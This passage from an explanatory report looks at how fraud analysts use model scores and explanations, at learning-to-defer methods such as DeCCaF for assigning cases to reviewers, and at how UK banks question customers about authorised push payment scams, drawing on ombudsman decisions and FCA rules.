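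Each condition also contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and about 39% with the real explanations, a difference of roughly eight frauds. The drop could be chance or a real harm that the experiment was too small to confirm. A benefit of similar size could also have gone undetected.

The analysts all worked through the stages in the same sequence, starting with the data alone, so some of the speed that seems to come from the score could be practice. They also approved more orders as the experiment went on, from 72% at the start to about 86% in the last stage, which used the fake explanations. A gradual drift towards approval might explain some of the missed frauds.

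Analysts saw SHAP before the other explanations, and they took 11 seconds longer per order with it than with the random inputs. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end. But analysts escalated 3.2% of orders with SHAP and 1.2% with the random inputs, and at ten minutes per escalation, that difference adds 12 seconds to the average time per order. The times are therefore no evidence that analysts spent less time at their own screens on the later explanations.

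The analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment. In their normal work they regularly hear how they are doing and which orders they got wrong. With that feedback, over a longer period, they might have learned when an explanation was worth reading. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than live work, and at least some of the three seem to have checked the values in the explanations more carefully than they might have on an ordinary day.

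Finally, every order came from the range in which the model was least certain. An analyst who knows that an order is in the review band already knows that its score is between 500 and 617, so the exact number adds little. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the model may also have relied on the signals that experienced analysts already notice. In that case the score would help analysts reach the same conclusion sooner, which fits the results. The score might do more for a reviewer who also saw orders with very high or very low scores.

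### Later studies of explanations

A more favourable result comes from computer security, where analysts also sort large numbers of alerts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four ways of presenting an AI system's recommendation to 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, who had to decide whether simulated alerts were real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms.

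| Presentation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Bar showing the system's confidence | 65% | 18.4 s |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s |
| Statement of what would have changed the result | 78% | 21.2 s |
| Confidence bar, with reasons available on request | 82% | 19.1 s |

The third kind is a counterfactual explanation, such as "this alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats." The combined version in the last row was 17 percentage points more accurate than the confidence bar and took less than a second longer.

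This is evidence that explanations can add something to a bare score, but it doesn't contradict the shop's results. The reasons may have contained decisive facts, such as an address on a threat list, whereas the shop's attributions mostly pointed to data that analysts could already see. The AI system's recommendations also came from a fixed template of rules, which is easier to explain than a model with 111 inputs. Each person judged only four alerts with each presentation. Nobody worked without the AI system, so the study cannot show whether any version was better than the alert data alone. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the recommendations as preliminary. In the study, novices also sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

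Another approach is to suggest where the reviewer should look. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that learns from past investigations which kinds of information are useful for which alerts. It displays evidence for and against each possible type of attack without recommending an answer. In a test on network intrusions, 13 people improved their accuracy by 21.1% and worked 24% faster with its help. None of them was a professional security analyst, and professionals may already know where to look. The assistant had also learned from simulated analysts.

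In two studies from 2026, people who investigate financial crime gave their views on different explanations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. The analysts found SHAP charts slow to read and hard to interpret without knowing how the model's inputs were defined. The developers added short summaries, written by a language model, that might mention "a sudden spike in inflows" instead of a variable name and a number. The analysts reported that the summaries helped them decide sooner whether an alert deserved a closer look.

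*Detection, Attribution, Narration* does not report a controlled comparison of the analysts' speed or accuracy with and without the score and its explanation. The shop's explanations already used plain descriptions instead of variable names, so clearer wording alone may not be enough to improve decisions.

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated explanations that traced the path of suspicious cryptocurrency transfers higher than lists of inputs, which left them to work out what somebody might be trying to do. A path could well be more useful, because an investigator can check each step. But higher ratings may not mean better decisions, since the shop's analysts also gave better ratings to explanations that did not improve theirs.

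Measurements of fraud analysts' performance are rare. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that a review takes about six minutes because its developers found no public figure. It also assumes that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review. The shop's analysts wrongly refused 8% to 19%, though on different cases. A bank using the simulator to plan its staffing would therefore first need to measure its own reviewers.

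### What analysts look at

In the interviews, the shop's analysts said they tried to build a picture of the customer from personal details, the card's history and other information. They used the explanations differently. One found them helpful for choosing which data to examine, but would take them seriously only if they regularly matched past experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. The third read the explanations carefully, checked them against the order, and expected to work faster after learning to trust them.

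The analysts mostly suggested ways to make explanations easier to check. They wanted to compare the stated reasons with other data and with their team's past decisions, and to know how accurate similar explanations had been. One asked for all the important information in a single window, because scrolling through a long page took time. The software could help with this by using the explanation to move the relevant parts of the order to the top.

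Morar, Baber and colleagues, in *Drilling into dashboards*, consider a different kind of help for card-fraud analysts. When an alert is too uncertain for an automatic response, the software suggests which pattern of fraud it has found, and the analyst uses a dashboard to decide whether the suggestion is right and what to do. A named pattern gives the analyst something definite to test. If the software suggests that a thief has copied a card, for example, the analyst can look for transactions in two distant places within an hour.

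The shop's analysts also needed to know what their managers currently wanted. They said that priorities change between clients and seasons, and that reviews may have to be faster around Black Friday. Some analysts specialise in expensive orders or particular regions, which matters when software assigns cases. Scores and attributions don't include any of this, although it affects how much suspicion justifies a refusal.

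In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency who look for sexual offences that the same person may have committed. They also tracked the analysts' eye movements and mouse clicks, because people's accounts of their own work can be incomplete. A model ranked 20 past crimes by the probability of a link to a new one, and coloured cells showed how much each of five factors, such as distance and similarity of behaviour, had contributed to that probability.

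Over 16 sessions, the analysts looked most often at each crime's reference number, which they needed to find the full record in another database. They looked next most often at distance and similarity of behaviour. They stopped looking at the probabilities partway down the list, but kept looking at distance and similarity of behaviour for crimes the model ranked lower.

The analysts also often used a table of the offenders' actions that did not depend on the model. In 12 of the 16 sessions they opened it at least ten times, usually to compare the new crime with a single earlier one. Habits varied widely, and one analyst opened it only once in each of two sessions. Woodhams and colleagues did not measure whether the links found were right, so the study shows how the analysts checked the model's output but not how well.

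The checking did expose one fault. During the sessions, the analysts pointed out that a chart comparing the crimes was displaying incorrect data. The researchers had not planned this as a test, and they had to discard their results for the chart.

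## Software that chooses which cases go to which analyst

The online shop sent its analysts the orders that its model could not clearly approve or refuse. That rule ignored whether an analyst would do better than the model on a given order, and which analyst would do best. Researchers, several of them at Feedzai, have built software that estimates both before it assigns a case. The software made fewer costly mistakes than simpler methods in most simulations, but its main fraud tests used simulated analysts.

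### When the model is unsure, the analyst may be too

Deferral means that a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. In the simplest method, deferral by uncertainty, the software hands over the cases with the least certain predictions. If a calibrated fraud score is *p*, the more likely label is correct with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. This probability is lowest at 0.5, so the software defers the cases with scores nearest to 0.5 until the team reaches capacity.

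Deferral by uncertainty, which sends analysts the orders the software is least sure about, can pick the wrong ones. For example, one order scores 0.5 because a thief is using the customer's own device and usual address. Sending it to an analyst gains nothing, because the analyst sees the same ambiguous records and is also right about half the time. Another order scores 0.3, so approving it would be right 70% of the time. An analyst who recognises the delivery address as a hotel and phones the reception would be right 95% of the time, so deferring orders like this one would prevent 25 mistakes in every 100.

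Analysts' accuracy may also depend on the type of fraud. *PixSim* assumes that analysts stop 85% of the payments they review when a thief has taken over the account, because the device gives clues, but only 55% when somebody has manipulated the customer into paying.

Choosing well between a person and a model can help more than improving either. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), volunteers and a model judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 99.4% of the time.

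### Estimating the person's errors as well

Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, adds an estimate of how likely the person is to be right about each case. The software defers when

*q* ≥ max(*p*, 1 − *p*),

where *q* is the probability that the analyst would decide this case correctly. In the example above, *q* is 0.5 for the first order and 0.95 for the second. Deferring the first makes no difference, so the analyst should get the second.

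The early methods were hard to use in a fraud team because, as Leitão and colleagues point out, the methods needed a decision from every person on every case in the training data. If nine analysts all reviewed the same cases, the team would get through only a ninth as many as if they each reviewed different ones.

Many of these methods also trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier could fail to learn how to score the cases that would go to analysts. Its scores for those cases would then be no use to the analysts, and it would perform badly if analysts were ill and it had to decide the cases itself. The methods also ignored workload, so they would send every case to one analyst if that person was better than everyone else at everything.

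### How DeCCaF assigns a day's cases

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) proposed DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework"), a method that avoids these problems.

DeCCaF first trains an ordinary classifier on all the past alerts, including those that analysts decided. A second model then learns how the analysts make mistakes. Each row of its training data holds the facts of a case, the true outcome, the one analyst who reviewed it, and whether that analyst was right. This single model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from everyone's decisions that a certain kind of application is difficult, and also that one analyst handles it better than the others.

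In practice, selective labels would make the true outcomes harder to obtain than they are in a simulation.

DeCCaF gives costlier mistakes more weight in training. In the main test setting, a wrongful refusal costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, so one missed fraud costs about as much as 18 wrongful refusals. With this weighting, the classifier's break-even point between approval and refusal is a 5.4% chance of fraud, the same threshold that the cost rule for a single order gives.

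The last step assigns a whole batch, such as one day's alerts. Let *q*ᵢⱼ be the estimated probability that option *j* gives the right decision on case *i*. The options are automatic approval, automatic refusal and each of the analysts. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if case *i* goes to option *j*, and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the values of *A* to

maximise ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *q*ᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ

subject to

∑ⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every case *i*, and

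∑ᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ = *H*ⱼ for every analyst *j*.

The first condition sends each case to exactly one place. The second gives analyst *j* exactly *H*ⱼ cases, though a team could make this an upper limit instead. (The published formula has "min" in place of "max", but the text makes clear that the aim is to maximise.) Managers can change *H* every day, for instance when somebody is on holiday, without retraining anything.

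The number of possible assignments grows very quickly with the size of the batch, so DeCCaF uses CP-SAT, a free optimisation program from Google. Proving that an assignment is the best possible can take an extremely long time, but in the tests, running the program for more than a minute brought no significant improvement.

### Three cases and two analysts

Suppose a team has three cases, and each of its two analysts has time for one. The model decides the remaining case. The table shows how likely each analyst and the model are to be right on each case, and a mistake is equally bad in every case.

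| | Model | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Case 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Case 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Analyst A is the best judge of all three cases but can take only one. A program that works down the list gives case 1 to A. Case 2 then goes to B, the best judge still available, and case 3 goes to the model. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.65 + 0.80 = 2.40.

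The best assignment gives case 2 to A and case 1 to B, for a total of 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.60 expected correct decisions. This reduces the expected number of mistakes from 0.6 to 0.4. Analyst A is slightly better than B on case 1 but far better on case 2, so assigning A to case 2 improves accuracy more. Deferral by uncertainty would also have sent cases 1 and 2 to the analysts, but it would not have determined which analyst got which case.

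The better assignment can change when some mistakes cost more than others. If a mistake on case 1 costs €900 and a mistake on either of the others costs €100, the first assignment has an expected loss of €100 and the second €120, because the first puts the stronger analyst on case 1.

DeCCaF's formula does not fully account for some cases having more at stake than others. Its training weights reflect which error is worse within a case, but the sum counts every case equally. With the costs from the main test, the same improvement in *q* saves about seven times as much on an application with a 50% chance of fraud as on one with a 2% chance. Multiplying each case's term by the expected cost at stake would correct this. For payment fraud, where the amounts vary, Alves and colleagues plan to study models that predict the cost of a decision directly.

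### What the simulations found

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) created *FiFAR*, a dataset of decisions by 50 synthetic fraud analysts, because no large public dataset recorded real analysts' decisions. It starts from a million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones. The researchers generated each analyst's decisions by flipping some of the correct answers, with a probability that depended on the application's details and a fraud model's score.

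They then tested three ways of distributing cases under 300 combinations of workload, absence and team. The table compares random assignment with an optimiser that used a model of each analyst's errors. With the full team, the third method, which worked through the batch one case at a time, also did worse than random assignment. The figures are total losses, in which a missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongful refusal as about 0.05. The fraud model on its own had a loss of 918.

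| Analysts available | Random assignment | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard analysts | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Analysts strongly swayed by the score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Analysts who use few details | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Analysts biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Involving the analysts helped, but trying to choose the right analyst for each case did more harm than good with the full team. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts would miss them. The optimiser did better with analysts whose mistakes followed a simple pattern.

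The optimiser also made the full team's decisions somewhat less unequal. With random assignment, the team refused legitimate applicants in the worse-treated age group about 3.4 times as often as those in the other group. With the optimiser, the ratio was between 2.7 and 3.1, because it had learned that analysts tended to wrongly refuse older people.

DeCCaF did better a year later with teams of nine new synthetic analysts. It learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst, and it had to assign about a tenth of the alerts to each analyst and about a tenth to the classifier. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, again counting a missed fraud as 1.

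| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Separate model for each analyst | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

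Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average, but they don't say which method they compared it with. It was probably the one with a separate model for each analyst, since the average reduction against that method, calculated from the costs in the table, is about 9%. The reduction is about 13% against random assignment and 25% against the classifier alone.

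DeCCaF was clearly better than its rivals in five of the six settings. In the other, the first row, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs, which could easily be chance. When wrongful refusals were given so little weight, the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would, so any benefit from the software must have come from choosing which cases to leave to the classifier.

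The size of the gain depends on how the researchers simulated the analysts. They set the analysts' average performance close to the classifier's and gave them different strengths and weaknesses, which leaves plenty to gain from matching people to cases. The simulated analysts' mistakes also followed a fixed formula based on data available to the software. A real analyst may judge a case correctly because of a phone call or a memory of an earlier fraud, which the software has no access to.

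In the setting of the second row, the synthetic analysts caught about 83% of the frauds they reviewed and wrongly refused 28% of the legitimate applications. The real analysts at the online shop caught 49% and wrongly refused 12% when they saw the score. The two groups had different cases and costs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect the same 8.4% from a real team. Better assignment also doesn't help catch frauds that raise no alert, which were almost half of all frauds when 5% of legitimate applications were flagged.

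### Analysts change during the day

DeCCaF assumes that an analyst who was good at a type of case last month is still good at it now, but accuracy can change even within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning.

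Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to such changes, using the time and the person's recent record. They tested it partly on real answers from three people who had each labelled 200 small images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be chance. Most of the benefit came from learning how each person's accuracy usually changed over a session. In a simulated version, the system lost at most 0.36 points when it wasn't told whether the person had been right.

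The answers came from real people, but they gave them before the system existed, so the test could not show how they would react to it. A record of who makes mistakes and when could also be used to monitor staff. Mou and colleagues want it used only to assign cases.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, add that assigning an analyst a case can make them worse at the next one. Their simulated experts improve as they warm up, then tire with every case they receive. The software therefore has to choose between using a person's attention now and saving it for a harder case later. The simulated experts recover completely overnight, but real people may not.

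Other recent methods address busy or absent reviewers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that learns when to consult human experts who may already have a queue. The system gets feedback late, and only on the cases it sends to the experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who come and go and whose accuracy can drift between perfect and random.

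Fraud also changes, and Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that no single way of assigning cases will work when new ones stop resembling the training data. Their software estimates how unreliable its predictions are because of what it has not learned, and switches to a different assignment policy when necessary. They report that it outperformed earlier methods in fraud detection while still allowing for costs and workloads.

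### What analysts infer from being sent a case

Simulations usually assume that people decide a deferred case as they would have without any software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

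The clinicians judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI system's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". On the difficult decisions, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy.

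However, clinicians who saw the message more often failed to treat patients who needed it than clinicians working without AI did. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Some may have thought the silence meant the system had found nothing, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. A fraud analyst who made the same inference would approve more frauds.

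In the wildlife experiment, Bondi and colleagues showed people photographs that the model had deferred, and varied whether they were told about the deferral and the model's prediction. By contrast with the clinicians' results, people were most accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. They answered only one question per photograph, whereas the clinicians saw some predictions for a patient but not others. People may look more closely when they know a case is hard, but they may mistake a missing prediction for an answer when other predictions are visible.

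The software's choice of analyst can also be evidence about whether a case is fraudulent. Suppose 15% of the orders in a shop's queue are fraudulent, but 40% of the orders the software sends to one specialist are. That specialist should start from a 40% chance of fraud when weighing further evidence. Analysts therefore need to know how common fraud is among the cases they receive, not only in the queue as a whole.

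### Judging analysts by the cases they get

An assignment program can make a good analyst look no better than a weaker one. In the example with three cases, analyst A was better than analyst B at all three, but under the best assignment both had a 90% chance of being right. Alves and colleagues warn that employers who compare analysts' error rates could penalise the people who are given the hardest work.

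The same filtering makes the software harder to correct. In the tests, DeCCaF learned from cases that analysts had received at random. Once in use, it learns about each analyst only from the cases it chose for that person. If it wrongly rates an analyst as poor at spotting forged documents and stops sending that analyst such cases, it will get no evidence that the rating is wrong. The analyst may also lose the skill through lack of practice, which would make the rating accurate. The simulated analysts could not lose skills this way, so the tests do not measure how serious the problem would be.

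Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some cases at random. This would allow fair comparisons between analysts, provide fresh data for retraining, and keep analysts in practice with a wider range of cases. In the second row of the DeCCaF results, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with DeCCaF. A team that assigned a tenth of its alerts at random and the rest with DeCCaF could expect a cost of about 3.46, giving up only a tenth of the benefit.

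## A bank payment the customer was tricked into making

Sending a case to the best analyst helps little if the file lacks the fact that would settle it. Banks have this problem with authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which criminals deceive people into sending money from their own accounts. The customer uses their usual phone, passes every security check and wants the payment to go through.

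A thief with a stolen password may leave traces in the bank's data, such as an unfamiliar device, but a scam that tricks the customer into making the payment often leaves none. Suppose two customers each send £5,000 to a new payee from their usual phones. One is paying a builder, and the other is paying a criminal posing as a police officer. If the bank's records of the two payments match, no analysis of those records can tell them apart. If 2% of such payments are scams, a calibrated model scores both at 0.02.

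The deciding facts are who asked for the money, what they promised or threatened, and whether someone is telling the customer what to say. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, calls this a problem of human context and suggests treating the customer as the key witness.

A phone call helps only if staff ask about those facts. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank breached own policy by failing to ask about purpose of payment* (2026) describes a New Zealand customer who sent $95,000 abroad in three transfers for a supposed cryptocurrency investment. His bank's system flagged the first transfer, and staff phoned him. They confirmed that he was making the payment himself, which ruled out a stolen password, but they did not ask what it was for and so did not check whether he was being tricked.

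### Miss Z's two calls with HSBC

British customers can take disputes with their banks to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Its decision *DRN-6128391*, from early 2026, concerns a customer identified as Miss Z. In December 2024, a caller claiming to work for a telecoms company told her that somebody had used her identity to buy a SIM card and commit fraud. The caller then put her through to a supposed official from her home country, who said she was under investigation for money laundering, told her to send her money for examination, and threatened her with repatriation if she refused.

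HSBC identified a risk, paused the payments and asked Miss Z to get in touch. The decision does not list the signals behind the alert. In a separate case from the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, HSBC told a customer that its system had flagged her payment because of the amount and because she had never paid that account before. Many honest payments are also large and go to a new payee.

Staff then questioned Miss Z by phone:

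| What staff asked | Her answer | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| What is the payment for? | Tuition fees, which a relative abroad would pass on | Criminals had demanded the money |
| Why not pay the institution directly? | It accepts payments only from local banks | This was part of the cover story |
| Have you had an unexpected call, for example from a police officer? | No | She had spoken to two impostors |
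| Has anyone told you to lie to the bank? | No | The criminals had |
| Are you on the phone with anyone else? | No | A criminal was coaching her as she spoke |

She also said the account details had come by message. Staff told her to phone her relative to confirm them, and held the payment until she had. She called back the next morning, gave the same answers and asked HSBC to go ahead.

HSBC later refunded 75% of her loss, accepting that it could have done more. An investigator at the ombudsman service recommended a full refund, but the ombudsman, Stephen Westlake, disagreed. He found that staff had asked appropriate questions and described the warning signs she was experiencing. Her answers were plausible and confident. A bank also has a duty to carry out its customers' instructions without unreasonable delay.

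Miss Z objected that HSBC had relied on what she told it, and said it should have known this was unreliable when a criminal is manipulating the customer. She argued that staff should have had her bring evidence to a branch. Westlake thought this would have been disproportionate and would probably have failed anyway, because the criminals were already supplying her with forged documents and could have coached her for the visit.

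The questions were good, but Miss Z reasonably criticized the check that followed. HSBC asked her to phone the relative and report back, so the result depended on the person whose story needed checking. If the bank had called the relative itself, the check would have been harder to fake, although an accomplice could have answered.

### When a better question would have worked

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5948893* had the opposite outcome. A Santander customer, Mr A, sent £30,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange in two payments in 2019 and 2020, for a scheme that supposedly used an algorithm to bet on sport. Before the first payment, Santander asked whether anyone had cold-called him, whether he had checked the company on the regulator's register, how he had obtained the account details and whether he had any suspicions.

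Mr A had said at the start of the call that he was investing, but nobody asked about the investment. The ombudsman said staff should have asked whether a third party was involved, how he had met them, what returns they had promised and whether he had managed to withdraw any money. There was no evidence that anyone had coached him to lie, so he would probably have mentioned his "broker" and the trading account. Santander had to refund the full loss with interest.

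Some of Mr A's answers had also been wrong. He denied that anyone had cold-called him, although the decision's summary begins with a phone call from the scammer. The ombudsman accepted that he had not meant to mislead the bank. The two outcomes therefore depended largely on predictions of how each customer would have answered questions that nobody asked.

### Testing whether people know more than the data

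A reviewer can improve on a fraud score by using information the model lacks or by weighing consequences the model doesn't account for. An expert may sometimes learn more from the same data than the model did, but a better model could too.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether an expert uses information that the data do not contain. The test takes pairs of cases with identical data and swaps the expert's decisions within each pair. If the expert used only the data, the swapped decisions should on average be as accurate as the originals. If swapping usually makes the decisions worse, the expert must have known something else. Comparing the expert's accuracy with a model's would not show this, because people can know something useful and still make worse decisions overall.

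The researchers tried their method on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score based on nine facts about the patient was available for comparison. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts and checked whether swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would change their accuracy. Most swaps made no difference, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A swap would have made the decisions less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only two. The researchers also shuffled the decisions at random 1,000 times, and no shuffled version was as accurate as the doctors' actual decisions.

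Yet the doctors' decisions were right only 55% of the time, because they admitted many people who turned out not to need hospital care. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and still caught 98% of the patients who needed it. So the doctors were less accurate than a simple rule, even though they used information that the score leaves out. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which is not part of the score. The test cannot identify which extra facts the doctors used.

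A bank could run the test on pairs of flagged payments with identical data, where staff stopped one payment and released the other after a call. The bank would need to find out whether the stopped payment was really a scam, which is the problem of selective labels again. The hospital researchers could largely avoid this problem because they had records of the treatment admitted patients needed and of discharged patients who came back.

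A bank would also want to know which payments justify a call. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,893 of the same patients who fell into 669 groups, each made up of people with identical data. Most groups were too small to show where a doctor's opinion helped. The researchers therefore combined patients whom no simple model could usefully tell apart into seven groups, and checked whether doctors' decisions predicted outcomes within each.

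*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied this method to chest X-rays. Doctors were no more accurate than the models on average, but their judgement improved predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. A bank might likewise find that calls improve predictions a lot for payments into supposed investments but only a little for rent payments.

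### What an answer is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure information by how much it could improve decisions. Let *R*(*D*) be the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the existing information *D*, and *R*(*D*, *V*) the best result with the new information *V* as well. The value of the new information is

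*R*(*D*, *V*) − *R*(*D*).

Suppose a bank has flagged 100 payments of £1,000, all with a score of 0.2, so about 20 are scams. Releasing a scam payment costs £1,000, and refusing a genuine one costs £100. If the bank has only the score to go on, it should refuse them all, which costs £8,000 for the 80 genuine payments.

Now staff ask each customer whether someone they have never met told them to make the payment. If everyone is truthful, 16 of the 20 victims and 8 of the 80 honest customers say yes. In the last column, criminals have coached half of those 16 victims to say no.

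| | Everyone truthful | Eight victims coached |
|---|---|---|
| Scams among those who say yes | 16 of 24 | 8 of 16 |
| Scams among those who say no | 4 of 76 | 12 of 84 |
| Best response to "no" | Release | Refuse |
| Total cost with the best responses | £4,800 | £8,000 |
| Value of asking | £3,200 | £0 |

If customers answer truthfully, asking the question saves £32 per payment, before the cost of staff time. If scammers have coached them, it saves nothing, because the bank should refuse the payment whatever they answer. Staff who took every "no" at face value would release 12 scams and refuse 8 honest payments, at a cost of £12,800, which would do more harm than never asking.

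The value of a customer's answer also depends on what the bank already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that AI advice can become more accurate without helping experts if it improves only on things they already know. Similarly, a call in which the customer only confirms the amount and the payee gives the bank almost no information beyond the score.

Guo and colleagues used their measure to adapt SHAP, the explanation method from the online shop, to highlight information that people had missed in their own decisions. In an experiment with online volunteers, showing these explanations alongside ordinary SHAP reduced errors more than showing SHAP alone.

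### Customers who keep to the script

Coached customers can mislead a bank even when it asks good questions, as Miss Z did. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5861491*, a customer's representative argued that open-ended questions would have exposed her cover story because it had no depth. The ombudsman had heard the customer mislead other firms in several calls and was not persuaded. An answer to an open question such as "How did you first hear about this?" is harder to rehearse than a "no", but these decisions don't measure how much open questions help.

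Some victims also believe the criminal more than the bank. In another case from the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, a man would not accept that he was the victim of a romance scam even after his daughter gave him proof. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5785381*, one bank blocked a woman's payments to a fake employer, so she sent about £3,700 through TSB instead. TSB questioned her without knowing about the block, and she was already opening two more accounts.

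These cases make questioning customers look ineffective partly because people complain to an ombudsman after money has gone to a criminal, so the calls that stopped a scam are missing. British banks told Frontier Economics, a consultancy, that specialist staff often had to talk to customers directly to "break the spell", but its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) does not report how often they succeeded.

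The best remedy is evidence that the criminal does not control. TSB would have learned more from the other bank than from its customer. Device data can help too. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5777407*, Bank of Scotland's system detected remote-access software on a customer's computer. The customer denied that anyone was helping him, but the detection gave staff a reason to doubt him, and they warned him about the software. He went ahead, and the ombudsman found that the bank had done enough.

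Banks can automate some of the questions. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5989578*, by September 2024 the Royal Bank of Scotland should have been using automated questions to narrow down the likely type of scam and choose a suitable warning. The ombudsman accepted that this approach also depends on customers answering accurately.

### How long a bank can hold a payment

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have had more time to make such checks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, explains the rules in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A bank can delay a sterling payment within the UK if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after it receives the order, and can then hold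 the payment until the end of the fourth. For an order that arrives on a Monday, the deadlines would be Tuesday and Friday.

Reasonable grounds need some objective factual basis, but not certainty. A bank should take its software's assessment into account, but the FCA stresses that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and is at first only a reason to enquire further. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or relevant third parties, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and it cannot continue the delay once it has established that it should make the payment.

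The bank must also tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, unless that would be unlawful or the bank suspects the customer is involved in the fraud. The explanation could make a victim reconsider, but a criminal listening in can use it to prepare the next answer.

### Who pays when the questions fail

Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims who sent money by Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Ramsey explains in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* that banks should normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and can deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency transactions. Banks can reject claims from customers who took part in the fraud or were particularly careless.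 In Miss Z's case, the ombudsman did not discuss the scheme and considered only whether HSBC could reasonably have prevented her loss.

Reimbursement changes the costs a bank has to weigh. Suppose calling a customer costs £20 in staff time and inconvenience, and a call stops a scam half the time. For a £4,000 payment that the scheme covers, the sending bank's share of a refund is about £2,000, so a call is worth making when the probability of a scam exceeds 2%. If the bank counts the whole £4,000 loss, including the receiving bank's share, the threshold falls to 1%. If scammers coach customers so well that calls stop only one scam in ten, the threshold based on the sending bank's share alone rises to 10%.

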